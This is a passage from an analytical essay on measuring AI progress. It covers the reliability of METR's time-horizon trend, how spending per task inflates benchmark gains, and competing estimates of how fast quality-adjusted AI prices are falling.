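To estimate the task length at which a model succeeds half the time, METR needs many tasks that the model fails about half the time. According to The Decoder, only five of the 228 tasks last 16 hours or longer, so a different result on one of them changes the success rate in that range by 20 percentage points. No task is longer than 30 hours. The upper end of the interval is therefore well beyond anything Mythos Preview attempted and comes from the shape of the fitted curve.

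The human times are least reliable for the longest tasks. METR had timed people on only five of the 31 tasks lasting eight hours or more, and used estimates for the rest.

Since May 2026, METR has warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable on this suite. An analyst who plots a model's result of "at least 16 hours" as 16 will see an apparent slowdown if the true figure is higher. Leaving the model out ends the trend before the strongest models.

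### Does a tenfold increase always mean the same thing?

METR's trend line treats equal multiples of task length as equal steps, so going from 3 minutes to 30 counts the same as going from 30 minutes to 5 hours. Nguyen and Fithian tested this assumption with the results of 26 AI models on all 228 tasks. They used item response theory to estimate how hard each task was for the models, and compared that with how long the task took people.

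Over most of the range, difficulty rises roughly in proportion to the logarithm of the time a task takes a human, but between 2 and 30 minutes it hardly rises. A model that can do 3-minute tasks therefore needs only a small improvement to do 30-minute tasks, and then a much larger one to do 5-hour tasks.

Estimates in the flat range are therefore fragile. If a 5-minute task is about as hard as a 20-minute one, a slight change in a model's success rate can greatly change the task length at which it succeeds 50% of the time. Nguyen and Fithian's estimates for some models with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes fall outside METR's 95% intervals. This sensitivity may partly explain why GPT-4's estimate fell so much when METR changed the tasks, although the revision does not establish that.

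A steadily improving series of models would cross the flat range quickly, so a chart of their true horizons would show a jump even though their ability had not accelerated. METR's chart smooths out this jump because its method assumes a straight-line relationship between difficulty and the logarithm of human time. When Nguyen and Fithian plotted the models' estimated abilities directly and rescaled them, the result was almost identical to METR's chart. METR's trend therefore probably tracks ability on these tasks better than it tracks actual task lengths.

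Nguyen and Fithian do not dispute the exponential growth, but they worry that the relationship could turn flat or steep again for longer tasks and that METR's standard method would not detect it.

### Why METR stands by the exponential trend

For models released up to March 2025, METR found that an exponential trend fitted much better than a straight-line or hyperbolic one. It rejects an S-shaped curve because it has seen no sign of growth slowing. But the early part of an S-curve also looks exponential, so data from that part provide very little information about where the ceiling is.

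One of the original paper's main authors gives the more important reason in a note for METR. The tasks span a factor of about 10,000 in length, so even large errors in individual horizons should not change the long-run slope much. On this view, it makes little difference to the slope whether GPT-2's horizon was half a second or three seconds.

The argument is right for a line through many models, because the models between GPT-2 and GPT-5 keep the slope stable. With only those two models, GPT-2's assumed time horizon matters more. The doubling time is about 160 days if that horizon is half a second and about 195 days if it is three seconds.

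Errors that change all task lengths by the same proportion don't affect the doubling time. For example, using the ordinary average of human times instead of the geometric mean would increase estimated task lengths by about 25% on average, but this would change the doubling time only if the percentage increase differed between short and long tasks.

*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) tested several such choices. Counting failed human attempts, which METR ignores, raised horizons by 28–47%. A systematic error as large as the typical spread between people moved horizons up or down by a factor of 2.3. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation.

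Errors that grow with task length distort the trend more, especially over short periods. Suppose METR's length estimates are correct for one-hour tasks but twice the true length for tasks it puts at around 12 hours. A measured rise in the horizon from 1 hour to 12 would then be a true rise from 1 hour to 6, or 2.6 doublings instead of 3.6. Tom Cunningham of METR has raised a similar concern about the acceleration in 2025, because most of the longer tasks have no measured human times.

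The true trend could also be steeper than METR estimates. ErnestScribbler could not test whether METR's harder tasks went to stronger professionals, who would finish them faster than the people who did the easy tasks would. If they did, METR has underestimated how long the hard tasks are.

The METR author stands by the estimate that task horizons double every six to seven months over the long run, and by the original extrapolation that they would reach one working month (167 hours) in 2030. That date now looks too late. If Mythos Preview's horizon was 16 hours in April 2026, the trend would reach 167 hours in early 2028 if horizons double every 196 days, or in mid-2027 if they double every 131 days.

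### Clean tasks and messy work

The most common criticism is about what the tasks leave out. METR's tasks are self-contained, need no knowledge of a particular company or code base, and have answers that a program can check. Yet Transformer's *Against the METR graph* observes that people who share the chart often imply that AI may soon replace a large part of human knowledge work. METR itself found that models did worse on messier tasks, and much worse when people judged the work as a whole instead of running automatic tests.

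A constant gap between clean and messy work would lower the horizon for messy work without changing its doubling time. But the gap may be growing, because developers can train models directly on tasks that a computer can check.

METR also tends to build tasks that current models fail but might complete within a year or two, so its task set could have the same selection effects as Humanity's Last Exam.

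Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues that the gap is large and growing. At 80% success, horizons extrapolated from METR's scale were 33 times those in OpenAI's data on its own internal work, and 41 times those in Google's. But the extrapolated horizons are predictions from models' ECI scores, not METR measurements, so some of the gap may come from converting scores into horizons.

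Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) widened METR's range of tasks in a November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. The update adds far longer and more open-ended tasks, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises a report by MIT Technology Review. Some capabilities were still improving exponentially, but models remained weaker at tasks requiring judgement than at coding.

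In one of the judgement tasks, models designed new AI evaluations. METR's researchers scored the designs and considered none of them useful. In another, models graded philosophical arguments and did worse than people. Results like these are hard to put on a time-horizon chart. If every model fails a type of task at every length, there is no length at which a model succeeds 50% of the time, and we can't tell whether models are improving at that work slowly, quickly or not at all.

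## How much of the measured progress was bought with more computation per task?

Most models score higher with a larger budget per task, which lets them reason for longer, use tools more or try again. Each model therefore has a curve of score against spending, and a published score is one point on it. If an analyst tests an old model with $1 per task and a new one with $100, the gap between their scores reflects both a better model and a bigger budget.

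The long-term trends mostly don't adjust for computation per task. For the ECI, Epoch uses a model's highest score at any setting. For its time horizons, METR lets each model work until its success rate stops rising. Both trends therefore include any gains from using more computation per task.

### Several measures from the same curves

METR's *Metrics of Agent Ability*, a survey by Tom Cunningham from July 2026, sets out the ways to turn such curves into a single number. They can disagree about which model is better. Suppose two models and a group of professionals attempt the same tasks, with these success rates:

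| Budget per task | Older model | Newer model | Professionals |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1 | 40% | 20% | 0% |
| $10 | 50% | 50% | 10% |
| $40 | 50% | 70% | 50% |
| $100 | 50% | 80% | 80% |
| $400 | 50% | 80% | 95% |

Four of METR's measures then give the following results:

| Measure | Older model | Newer model |
|---|---|---|
| Score at a fixed expenditure of $1 | 40% | 20% |
| Score at a fixed expenditure of $100 | 50% | 80% |
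| Expenditure needed to score 50% | $10 | $10 |
| Expenditure needed to score 80% | never reaches it | $100 |
| Lowest cost of a correct answer | $2.50 | $5 |
| Expenditure horizon | $40 | $100 |

Most benchmarks report the score at a fixed expenditure. This works well if scores level off at low expenditure, but here which model scores highest depends on the budget. The expenditure needed to reach a fixed score shows how fast a given ability gets cheaper, but it is undefined for a model that never reaches that score.

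The cost of a correct answer is the cost of one attempt divided by its chance of success, assuming that the user can recognise a correct answer and that a retry is as likely to succeed as the first attempt. The older model looks cheapest by this measure, but it still fails half the tasks, even though its $400 budget would pay for 400 one-dollar attempts. It probably fails the same tasks every time, and for those the cost of a correct answer is infinite.

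The expenditure horizon is the largest budget at which a model does at least as well as people given the same money. It has no finite value once a model beats people at every budget, and it is unstable if the curves of performance against budget for the model and for people have similar slopes.

METR (2026) tried this last measure on the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model to a set standard as quickly as possible. METR interviewed two leading contributors, had an AI model estimate the hours behind each record, and concluded that people spend roughly $2,500 of labour on each 1% speed-up. It then gave six AI models up to $10,000 each, including the cost of their experiments. GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 found no speed-up that was confirmed by a re-run, so their horizons were $0. GPT-5.5's horizon was $2,300 and Claude Opus 4.8's was $3,300.

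These figures depend heavily on the assumed cost of human work. If a 1% speed-up costs people $1,000, the horizons drop to $160 for GPT-5.5 and $120 for Opus 4.8, which reverses their order. If it costs $10,000, they rise to $9,400 and $14,400, which for Opus 4.8 is 120 times the horizon at $1,000.

### The price of a fixed score and the price of the best score

In *The Price of Progress*, Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2026) measured how the cost of running benchmarks changed between April 2024 and November 2025. They multiplied the number of tokens each model used on a benchmark, taken from Epoch AI's data, by the lowest token prices on archived pages of Artificial Analysis, a company that tracks token prices. Counting tokens matters because a reasoning model can have a lower price per token than an older model and still cost more per question. Of the benchmarks, GPQA Diamond had the most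 data, with 138 observations of 93 models, and SWE-bench Verified had the least, with 21 observations of 19 models.

For each benchmark, they fitted

log(price of running the benchmark) = β₀ + β₁ × log-odds of the score + β₂ × time + error,

where β₂ gives the yearly change in the log price at a given score. Their main sample leaves out any model that an earlier one had beaten on both score and price.

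| Benchmark | Yearly fall in price, main sample | 90% interval | Yearly fall, all models |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond | 5.3-fold | 2.4 to 11.5 | 3.8-fold |
| Mock AIME | 11.7-fold | 5.3 to 25.9 | 7.0-fold |
| SWE-bench Verified | 4.7-fold | 0.7 to 32.2 | 1.6-fold |

Gundlach and colleagues summarise their main results as a 5- to 10-fold fall in price a year, although the interval for SWE-bench Verified is wide enough to include a price rise. They argue that the main sample is the one that matters to customers, who will usually buy the cheapest model that is good enough. But the filter used for that sample also steepens the measured fall, because it discards later models that cost more without scoring higher.

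Prices fell 31-fold a year among models scoring in the top range on GPQA Diamond, compared with 1.7-fold a year among those in the bottom range.

The estimate also depends on which variable the regression predicts. Gundlach and colleagues fitted a second equation that predicts the score from time and price. Its published coefficients are consistent with the first equation only if price is entered as a base-10 logarithm. In that case, solving it for price gives a yearly fall of about 16-fold on GPQA Diamond, compared with 5.3-fold from the first equation. The first equation treats all the scatter as noise in prices, while the second treats it as noise in scores. If both are noisy, the true rate is probably somewhere between the two estimates.

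To separate the causes of the fall, the paper uses open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Competition should keep their prices close to the cost of the hardware, so a fall in their prices should mostly reflect better technology. Prices in the main sample of open models fell 4.6-fold a year on GPQA Diamond and 4.7-fold on Mock AIME. Hardware got about 30% cheaper each year for the same performance, which accounts for a factor of 1.43. Gundlach and colleagues attribute the remaining factor of about 3 to better algorithms, a category that includes training data and model design. They attribute the faster fall among closed models to shrinking profit margins. Comparing the rates for all models with those for open models gives this split:

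| Yearly factor | GPQA Diamond | Mock AIME |
|---|---|---|
| Cheaper hardware | 1.43 | 1.43 |
| Competition | 1.15 | 2.49 |
| Better algorithms | 3.2 | 3.3 |
| All three multiplied | 5.3 | 11.7 |

The estimate for algorithms is whatever the other two factors leave unexplained, so it includes any errors in them. It also depends on how the models are filtered. Across all open models, the price of a given GPQA Diamond score fell only 1.2-fold a year, which is less than the fall in hardware prices and would imply that algorithms got worse.

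The cost of reaching a fixed score fell, while the cost of running the best-scoring model rose 3- to 18-fold a year. Both can happen at once. For example, if computation becomes ten times cheaper but the next improvement needs a hundred times as much of it, the best score costs ten times as much.

Part of the rise in scores therefore came from higher spending. In the main sample, the log-odds of a correct answer on GPQA Diamond rose by 1.30 a year, but by only 0.68 with price held constant, so about half of the measured progress was associated with higher prices. The reduction was smaller on Mock AIME (from 2.6 to 2.2) and SWE-bench Verified (from 1.1 to 0.89). When Gundlach and colleagues looked only at the seven models that set records on GPQA Diamond, controlling for price did not change the rate. But the cost of these models rose steadily, and seven models are too few to separate the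 effect of price from that of time.

### How the budget changes comparisons between generations

Regressions like these compare models that evaluators happened to run at different costs. A more direct approach is to give every model the same large budget and record its score as it uses that budget. McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026), mainly at the UK AI Security Institute, did this in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* for six models released between May 2025 and March 2026. The models could submit up to 999 answers per attempt, and summarised their earlier work when they ran short of space in their context windows.

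| Benchmark | Usual budget (tokens) | Larger budget (tokens) | Average gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 points |
| FrontierMath | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 points |
| Terminal-Bench 2.0 | up to 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 points |
| SWE-Bench Pro (programming) | up to 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 points |
| HealthBench (medical advice) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 points |

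Some of these gains would be hard to obtain in real work. An attempt counted as a success if any of its submissions was correct, and in half of the attempts the model learned after each submission whether it was right. On Humanity's Last Exam, the gain was 15.5 points with that feedback and 8.3 without it.

A small token budget can hide progress. On FrontierMath, the two oldest models stopped benefiting from extra tokens sooner than most of the newer ones, so the gap between generations was larger at 10 million tokens than it would have been at a tight limit. McFadyen and colleagues also examined how newer models improved on individual tasks, adding one of the security institute's sets of hacking challenges. Newer models solved a wider range of tasks on all six benchmarks and solved them more consistently on five, but needed significantly fewer tokens on only four. A measure of cost at a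 fixed score would miss much of this progress, because the older models could not solve some of the tasks at any tested budget.

A large budget can also help older models more than newer ones. When McFadyen and colleagues split the same total budget among ten separate attempts and counted a task as solved if any attempt succeeded, the older models tended to gain more on all five main benchmarks. On FrontierMath, three of the newer models did worse than with one long attempt. Switching from one attempt to ten could therefore make progress look slower.

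McFadyen and colleagues recommend comparing model generations at matched budgets, over a wide range of budgets. Their own comparison matches the number of tokens, but the price per token varies between models, so the comparison doesn't show what each generation achieves for the same money. Their FrontierMath results also come from only 12 problems.

### Ord's argument

The argument that recent progress depends on rising spending comes mainly from the philosopher Toby Ord. Developers train reasoning models with reinforcement learning, which rewards correct answers. This training improves the models but also teaches them to write much longer answers, which raises the cost of every run.

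Ord's *Evidence that Recent AI Gains are Mostly from Inference-Scaling* (2025) tries to separate the gains from training from the gains from longer output. Ord compared Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet with the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which he assumed was its starting point. He plotted the newer model's scores against output length and estimated its score at the older model's shorter output length. He attributed the improvement at that length to training and the rest to longer output.

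| Benchmark | Gain at the same length | Gain from longer output | Share from longer output |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH Level 5 | 6 points | 28 points | 82% |
| GPQA Diamond | 9 points | 15 points | 63% |
| Mock AIME | 4 points | 45 points | 92% |

The comparison covers one pair of models from the start of the reasoning era, so it cannot show what drove later progress. The split also credits longer output with every gain that required both training and longer output. If the older model would have gained nothing from writing 30 times as much, the extra output helped only because of the training, and crediting training with the whole gain would be just as fair.

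In a later essay, *Are the Costs of AI Agents Also Rising Exponentially?* (2025), Ord asked what AI costs per hour of human work. He used a METR chart that shows how each model's time horizon grows with the budget for a task. Dividing the budget by the horizon gives an hourly cost. Grok 4 cost $0.40 an hour at its cheapest point and $13 an hour where its curve began to level off. GPT-5 cost about $13 an hour at a horizon of 45 minutes and $120 an hour at two hours, the same as a human engineer. OpenAI's o3 cost $350 an hour at its full horizon of an hour and a half.

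Models with longer horizons also tended to have higher hourly costs, which Ord considers moderate evidence that hourly costs are rising exponentially. If so, METR's trend increasingly shows what models can do regardless of cost, and practical use will fall further behind it. Ord points out that the sample was small and that the costs of OpenAI's models, which had the highest hourly costs in his analysis, were estimates based on o1, an expensive earlier model.

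### Falling prices and longer tasks

One reply is that high costs do not last. Jean-Stanislas Denain, in Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026), agrees with Ord that models often need a lot of computation to solve new, harder tasks. But Ord's cost analysis included only models that were among the best when they came out, so it could not show how cheaply later models do the same work. In April 2025, o4-mini needed about 43 million output tokens to score 27% on FrontierMath, while in December GPT-5.2 needed about 5 million. GPT-5.2's tokens cost more, so the total cost fell about threefold over eight months, equivalent to fivefold a year. Denain very roughly estimates the general rate at 5- to 10-fold a year, similar to the estimate by Gundlach and colleagues.

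He adds that benchmarks may exaggerate the fall, because developers often make cheap models by training them to imitate larger ones, and such models seem to do better on benchmarks than in other work. Even if the fall is real, it addresses only part of Ord's concern. A customer who can wait two years for a given ability will get it cheaply, but the trend in the best models' scores still partly reflects their rising cost at release.

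Another reply is that the cost per task may have risen because the tasks got longer. Greenblatt (2026), in *Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"*, points out that longer tasks take more work, whether a person or a model does them. If a model spends $3 on a task that takes a person one hour, and its successor spends $30 on a ten-hour task, the cost per task has risen tenfold, but the cost per hour of equivalent human work is still $3. Greenblatt suspected that most progress in 2025 was of this kind, but he illustrated the idea with invented data.

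METR's published results support him. They include token counts for most attempts, so these attempts can be priced at the rates on OpenRouter, a marketplace for AI models. For tasks close to a model's own 50% time horizon, the typical successful attempt cost about 3% of what a person would have cost, and this share did not rise from one leading model to the next. Capping spending per task at a small fraction of the human cost also barely slowed the trend. From 2024 onwards, horizons doubled every 3.0 to 3.3 months under every cap, including one as low as 1/32 of the human cost.

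These figures contradict Ord's because his method divides a spending limit by a time horizon, and the limit can be far above the cost of a typical task. To reach a two-hour horizon, a model has to succeed at some tasks much longer than two hours, and the limit has to cover the most expensive of them. GPT-5's successful attempts at tasks of one to two hours cost a median of $1.29, but it needed a limit of more than $10 to reach a horizon in that range. The method overstates the typical cost of success by 9 to 64 times, and this varies too much between models to reveal a trend.

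The 3% figure counts only successful attempts, and a model may succeed mostly on the cheaper tasks of a given length. Including failures raises the cost for several early reasoning models, but there is still no upward trend. The token counts also don't separate input from output, which have different prices, so the calculation assumes equal amounts of each.

Longer tasks cannot explain the results on GPQA Diamond, because its questions never change. Human experts would take as long to answer them now as in 2024, so higher spending on them means spending has risen relative to human cost. But spending started very low. The median cost of running the whole benchmark once was eight cents among the models that were ever in Gundlach and colleagues' main sample.

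### When to count the extra spending

Whether to subtract the effect of higher spending depends on the question. A government that wants to know what a well-funded attacker could do with AI should include that effect and test models with the largest budget it can afford. A researcher who wants to know how much the models themselves have improved should compare them at the same budget, and do so for more than one budget, because the gap between two models can change with the amount spent.

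For questions about replacing human work, the useful measure is AI's cost as a share of what people would charge for the same task. Higher spending counts as progress if it pays for longer tasks at a constant share. If the share rises, some of the improvement came from using up AI's cost advantage. That part cannot continue indefinitely, so a forecaster should subtract it before extending the trend. If AI costs 3% as much as people do, spending on a task could rise about 33-fold, or five doublings, before it matched the human cost.

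## How fast has the price of AI fallen at constant quality?

Estimates of how fast AI prices are falling at constant quality range from about 7% to more than 99% a year. The studies cover different periods and markets, and they hold quality constant in different ways. Some follow individual models, others fit a line through the whole market, and others look only for the cheapest model that reaches a given score.

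Economists often state price falls as log rates, the annual change in the natural logarithm of the price. For small changes, a log rate is nearly the same as a percentage, so a log fall of 0.07 is about 7%. The two diverge for larger changes, so a log fall of 0.51 is 40%, 0.69 is 50%, and 2.3 is 90%. Log rates are convenient because they can be added across years, whereas two successive falls of 40% make a total fall of 64%, not 80%.

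Zhu's price index is the best one to examine in detail because Zhu calculated it in several ways and tested the capability scale it depends on.

### The regression behind the index

Zhu collected 21,024 posted prices, nearly all from archived web pages. The prices that could be matched to capability scores cover 701 listings of 500 models, where a listing is one model on one seller's price list. The regression is

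log p = α + βθ + δ_t + ε

Here p is the posted price per million tokens in month t, θ is the model's capability, α is a constant and ε is what the other terms don't explain. The price gradient β is the rise in log price for each extra standard deviation of capability. At a gradient of 0.56, a model one standard deviation more capable costs about 1.75 times as much.

The month effect δ_t measures how expensive a model of any given capability is in month t. If next month's models have the same prices as this month's but are one standard deviation more capable, δ falls by 0.56. Converting the month effects back from logs gives the price index.

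The extra price that sellers charge for capability fell over the period. One standard deviation of capability multiplied the price by 3.5 in the first 13 months of data and by 1.9 in the last 13 (gradients of 1.24 and 0.63, using each model's best-guess capability score). A single gradient for the whole period would undervalue early improvements and overvalue later ones. Zhu instead fits the regression to a 13-month window that moves forward a month at a time, and keeps only the change between each window's last two months. The index chains together 18 of these monthly changes.

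### A fall without price cuts

The regression makes the unexplained parts average zero in each month. Comparing two months' averages therefore gives an exact identity:

δ_t − δ_(t−1) = (change in mean log price) − β × (change in mean capability)

The first part is the price term, and the second, with its minus sign, is the quality term. From January 2025 to July 2026, the price term added 0.07 a year to the index. The average capability of the models on sale rose by 1.46 standard deviations over those 18 months. Based on the regression estimates, the quality term therefore subtracted 0.58 a year. Together, the two terms lowered the index by 0.51 a year, with a 95% interval from 0.11 to 0.89.

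Matched-model methods give a fall of only 0.07 a year over the same months. They miss 86% of the fall in Zhu's index, although the interval is wide, from 37% to 97%. Individual listings got slightly cheaper, but the average price of the models on sale rose because models entered and left the market.

All of the index's fall thus comes from more capable models entering the market. This fall is roughly the gain in capability multiplied by the price gradient, and both depend on the capability scale. An index driven by price cuts would be much less sensitive to errors in that scale.

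The fall also came in a few steps:

| Month | Change in the log index | Important new models |
|---|---|---|
| February 2025 | −0.15 | DeepSeek-R1, o3-mini |
| May 2025 | −0.10 | GPT-4.1 mini and nano |
| September 2025 | −0.23 | GPT-5 mini and nano |

In each of these months, listings that were already on sale moved the log index by at most 0.002. GPT-5 nano alone accounts for 43% of September's fall. February and September together account for half of the total fall. Starting the calculation one month later, after the February drop, lowers the yearly rate from 0.51 to 0.43. The index did not fall at all in the first seven months of 2026. The rate of 0.51 therefore reflects a few launches in 2025, and Zhu warns against using it as a forecast.

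### Three ways to handle uncertain capability scores

Nobody knows a model's true capability, and estimates of it vary greatly in precision. The largest standard error in Zhu's data is about 25 times the median.

Random errors in measured capability normally flatten the relationship between capability and price. If some cheap models look stronger than they are and some expensive ones look weaker, price appears to rise less with capability than it does. The index then adjusts too little for improvements in capability. Zhu compares three ways of handling this problem.

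The simplest treats the best-guess scores as exact, which gives a fall of 0.89 a year.

Regression calibration pulls uncertain scores towards an average. Zhu's main version uses the average for models that first appeared in the price data in the same month. A model's calibrated distance from that average is its original distance multiplied by

τ² / (τ² + s²),

where τ² is the variance of true capability around the average and s is the model's standard error. With Zhu's estimate of 0.275 for τ², a model with the median error of 0.135 keeps 94% of its distance from the average, while one with an error of 1 keeps only 22%. This gives a fall of 0.75 a year, and two other choices of average give 0.63 and 0.79.

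The third treatment, which Zhu chose before running the analysis, uses plausible values. For each model, Zhu draws 20 possible capability values from the range consistent with its benchmark scores, calculates the index with each set of draws and combines the results. Zhu makes these draws without using prices, so they add noise unrelated to price and further flatten the relationship between price and capability. The gradient is typically 61% of its value with best-guess scores, and the index falls by 0.51 a year.

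| Treatment | All ten anchor benchmarks | Without six suspect anchors |
|---|---|---|
| Plausible values (chosen in advance) | 0.51 (0.11 to 0.89) | 0.34 (−0.17 to 0.79) |
| Regression calibration | 0.75 (0.43 to 1.07) | 0.35 (−0.001 to 0.71) |
| Best-guess scores | 0.89 (0.59 to 1.19) | 0.38 (0.04 to 0.72) |

A negative bound means a price rise. The central estimates range from 0.34 to 0.89, which correspond to price falls of 29% to 59% a year.

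Zhu does not know which treatment is right. Plausible values have a known bias towards a slower fall, so 0.51 is probably too low if all ten anchors are sound. Correcting for random error by calibration should usually steepen the gradient, but here it lowered the median gradient from 1.00 to 0.82. The errors may not be the simple random errors that the method assumes.

### The audit of the scale

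The table's two columns differ because of Zhu's audit of the ten anchors. Zhu tested whether models with the same estimated capability but different release dates do equally well on each anchor. For example, if newer models do better on GSM8K than their other results predict, they may have trained on its questions.

The planned main test compared models released before and after a benchmark's publication. This matches the way contamination happens, but for seven of the ten anchors, nearly all the models came out after publication. A second test grouped models by release year and allowed for scores bunching near the ceiling. It could be run on nine anchors, and six behaved differently across years: GSM8K, GPQA Diamond, MMLU (broad knowledge), WinoGrande and HellaSwag (common sense), and ARC (school science questions, unrelated to ARC-AGI). The other three, MATH Level 5, Mock AIME and WeirdML,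 passed.

This pattern could come from contamination, but models from different years differ in other ways too. For instance, developers may have shifted effort from factual knowledge to reasoning, which would change how newer models do on a knowledge test relative to a mathematics test.

The remaining anchors may not be clean either. The main test could be applied only to Mock AIME, WeirdML and METR's time horizons, and it flagged all three. Zhu kept them in the reduced set, which excludes only the six anchors that failed the second test. The audit therefore shows how much the index depends on the choice of anchors, but not which set gives the right answer.

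Zhu's two scales rank the models almost identically, with the correlation of 0.998 mentioned earlier. They differ greatly in the value they place on a unit of capability. With best-guess scores, the results are:

| | All ten anchors | Without the six |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain over 18 months | 1.48 standard deviations | 1.55 standard deviations |
| Median price gradient | 1.00 | 0.48 |
| Price term, per year | +0.07 | +0.07 |
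| Quality term, per year | −0.96 | −0.46 |
| Index, per year | −0.89 | −0.38 |

(The last column does not add up exactly because of rounding.)

Removing the tests suspected of contamination hardly changed the measured gain in capability, although one might expect such tests to exaggerate how much newer models had improved. Removing them did change the distances between models at different prices, which roughly halved the gradient.

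The two versions differ most in the early data. In the first 13-month window, the gradient is 1.24 with all ten anchors and 0.27 without the six, compared with 0.63 and 0.49 in the last window. Nearly all of the fall in the index happened in 2025, so the scales differ most in the period that most affects the result.

### Why the ranking does not settle the distances

Two scales can rank every model in the same order and still give different price indices. Suppose three old models sell for $1, $2 and $4, and a new model that is better than all three launches at $4.

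| | Price | Position on scale 1 | Position on scale 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old model A | $1 | 0 | 0 |
| Old model B | $2 | 1 | 2 |
| Old model C | $4 | 2 | 4 |
| New model D | $4 | 3 | 5 |

Both scales rank the models A, B, C, D, and both put D one unit ahead of C. On scale 1, each unit doubles the price, so a model as good as D would have cost $8 before D arrived. D costs $4, so the quality-adjusted price has halved. On scale 2, the price doubles every two units, so a model as good as D would have cost about $5.66, and the quality-adjusted price has fallen by 29%. In logs, the fall on scale 2 is exactly half the fall on scale 1.

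The index depends on the size of the newest gap relative to the older ones. A rank correlation, which would be 1 here, does not measure that.

Zhu's comparisons with outside measures have the same weakness. Zhu's capability estimates have a rank correlation of 0.93 with the ECI across 504 models and agree fairly well with LMArena, a ranking based on human preferences. Zhu considers these comparisons the least informative part of the audit because almost any competent measure of capability would pass.

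### A revised rate and a withdrawn result

The first version of Zhu's paper reported a log fall in price of 0.73 a year between January 2025 and August 2026. The current version stops in July and reports 0.51 a year. Together these rates imply that the price fell about 32% in August alone (a log fall of about 0.39), far more than in any other month.

The apparent fall in price between July and August came from a change of source. August was the only month for which Zhu took prices from live web pages. Of July's 295 listings, 286 disappeared in August, and 233 of August's 242 listings were new. But 203 models had a price in both months, though not always under the same name, and their median price change was zero.

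Zhu had set a rule in advance that would have kept August in the index, but dropped the month after seeing its result. Such a change would normally be suspicious, but this one weakened the paper's main finding, and the unchanged prices of the 203 models are good evidence for excluding August.

Zhu also withdrew a result about the price per completed task. Zhu estimated this price by multiplying each model's token price by the number of output tokens it used on a fixed set of tests. But the token counts came from a single round of measurements in July or August 2026, so two-thirds of the observations rely on counts measured after the month in question. Three versions of the index gave log changes of +0.31, +0.79 and −0.48 a year over different periods. Every interval included zero, so these data cannot show whether the price per completed task rose or fell.

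The token price is a poor substitute for the cost of completing a task. *The Price Reversal Phenomenon* (Zou, 2026) tested eight reasoning models on 12 kinds of task and found that in 32% of comparisons between two models, the one with the lower list price cost more in total. Gemini 3 Flash's list price was 80% below GPT-5.4's, but its actual cost was 38% higher, which implies that it used roughly seven times as many tokens. Even a single model's cost can be unpredictable, because the number of reasoning tokens varied by up to 9.7 times across repeated runs of the same question.

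A per-token price index doesn't account for how many tokens a model uses per task. It overstates how quickly work is getting cheaper if each new generation of models uses more tokens, and understates it if newer models use fewer, as GPT-5.2 did on FrontierMath.

### What buyers choose

Zhu's index weights every listing equally, whether or not anyone uses it. Zhang, Zhang and Xu (2026), in *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital*, weight models by the number of tokens that customers buy on the OpenRouter marketplace. Their hedonic regression covers February 2024 to October 2026. It controls for a model's capability, its output speed, how much text it can take in at once, whether it is a reasoning model and whether its weights are open. They estimate that prices fell by 71% a year, a log rate of 1.24.

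As in Zhu's data, the fall came through new models, since list prices changed in only 3.5% of weekly observations. Zhang and colleagues' matched-model index fell by 14% a year when every model counted equally, but rose by about 11% a year when weighted by tokens. Two popular models, Gemini 2.5 Flash and DeepSeek V4 Flash, started with low promotional prices that their sellers later raised. A matched-model index can include those increases without measuring how good the original offers were.

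Weighting by use probably explains much of the gap between the two hedonic estimates. Zhu's single regression on all months from February 2024 to July 2026, nearly the same period, gave an unweighted log fall of only 0.26 a year, with an interval that included zero. In a smaller test on 56 models with usage data for 2025, weighting by tokens raised Zhu's estimate from 1.94 to 3.07. Even without weights, these models got cheaper much faster than the whole panel, so the selection of models also matters.

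Neither set of weights is right for every purpose. An unweighted index gives an obscure model as much influence as the market leader. But OpenRouter's customers are mostly software developers who can switch models by changing one line of text, and Zhang and colleagues describe them as the buyers most sensitive to price and capability. The data exclude large companies with negotiated contracts, which probably move to new models more slowly.

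Both indices also use list prices, so they understate the fall in what customers paid if private discounts grew during the period, and overstate it if discounts shrank.

### The range of estimates

Zhu compares the hedonic rate with an OECD index that covers several kinds of AI model, including some, such as image generators, that are not in Zhu's data. The index fell by about 80% in total from March 2023 to January 2025, or 0.88 a year in logs.

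*Our AI work*, from Jonathan Haskel's group (Haskel 2026), gives a lower figure, with quality-adjusted prices of AI services falling by 30%, but does not state the period or the method. If the 30% is a yearly fall, the log rate of decline is 0.36, close to Zhu's estimates without the suspect anchors.

The largest estimates come from studies that choose a benchmark score and track the price of the cheapest model that reaches it. Ben Cottier and colleagues at Epoch AI found that this price fell by a factor of between 9 and 900 a year, depending on the score and the benchmark. According to Epoch AI's *top 10 data insights and gradient updates of 2025*, their data cover April 2023 to March 2025 and the prices are per token.

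A more recent Epoch study, *The plunging price of thought* (Roodman 2026), measures the cost of running the test itself. It uses five benchmarks in mathematics, science and games of skill, and finds that the cost of a given score has fallen by about 47% a quarter since 2023, or 13-fold a year.

| Estimate | Period | What the method follows | What it holds constant | Log fall per year | Equivalent fall |
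|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhu, matched models | Jan 2025 to Jul 2026 | Each listing's own token price | The model | 0.07 | 7% |
| Zhu, hedonic | Jan 2025 to Jul 2026 | All listings, equally weighted | Capability | 0.51 (0.34 to 0.89 across methods) | 40% |
| Zhang and colleagues, hedonic | Feb 2024 to Oct 2026 | Models on OpenRouter, weighted by tokens | Capability, speed, context length, model type | 1.24 | 71% |
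| OECD | Mar 2023 to Jan 2025 | Several kinds of model, weighted by assumed demand | Model characteristics | 0.88 | 59% |
| Haskel | Not stated | AI services | Quality, method not stated | 0.36, if yearly | 30% |
| Cottier and colleagues | Apr 2023 to Mar 2025 | Cheapest token price | A benchmark score | 2.2 to 6.8 | 9-fold to 900-fold |
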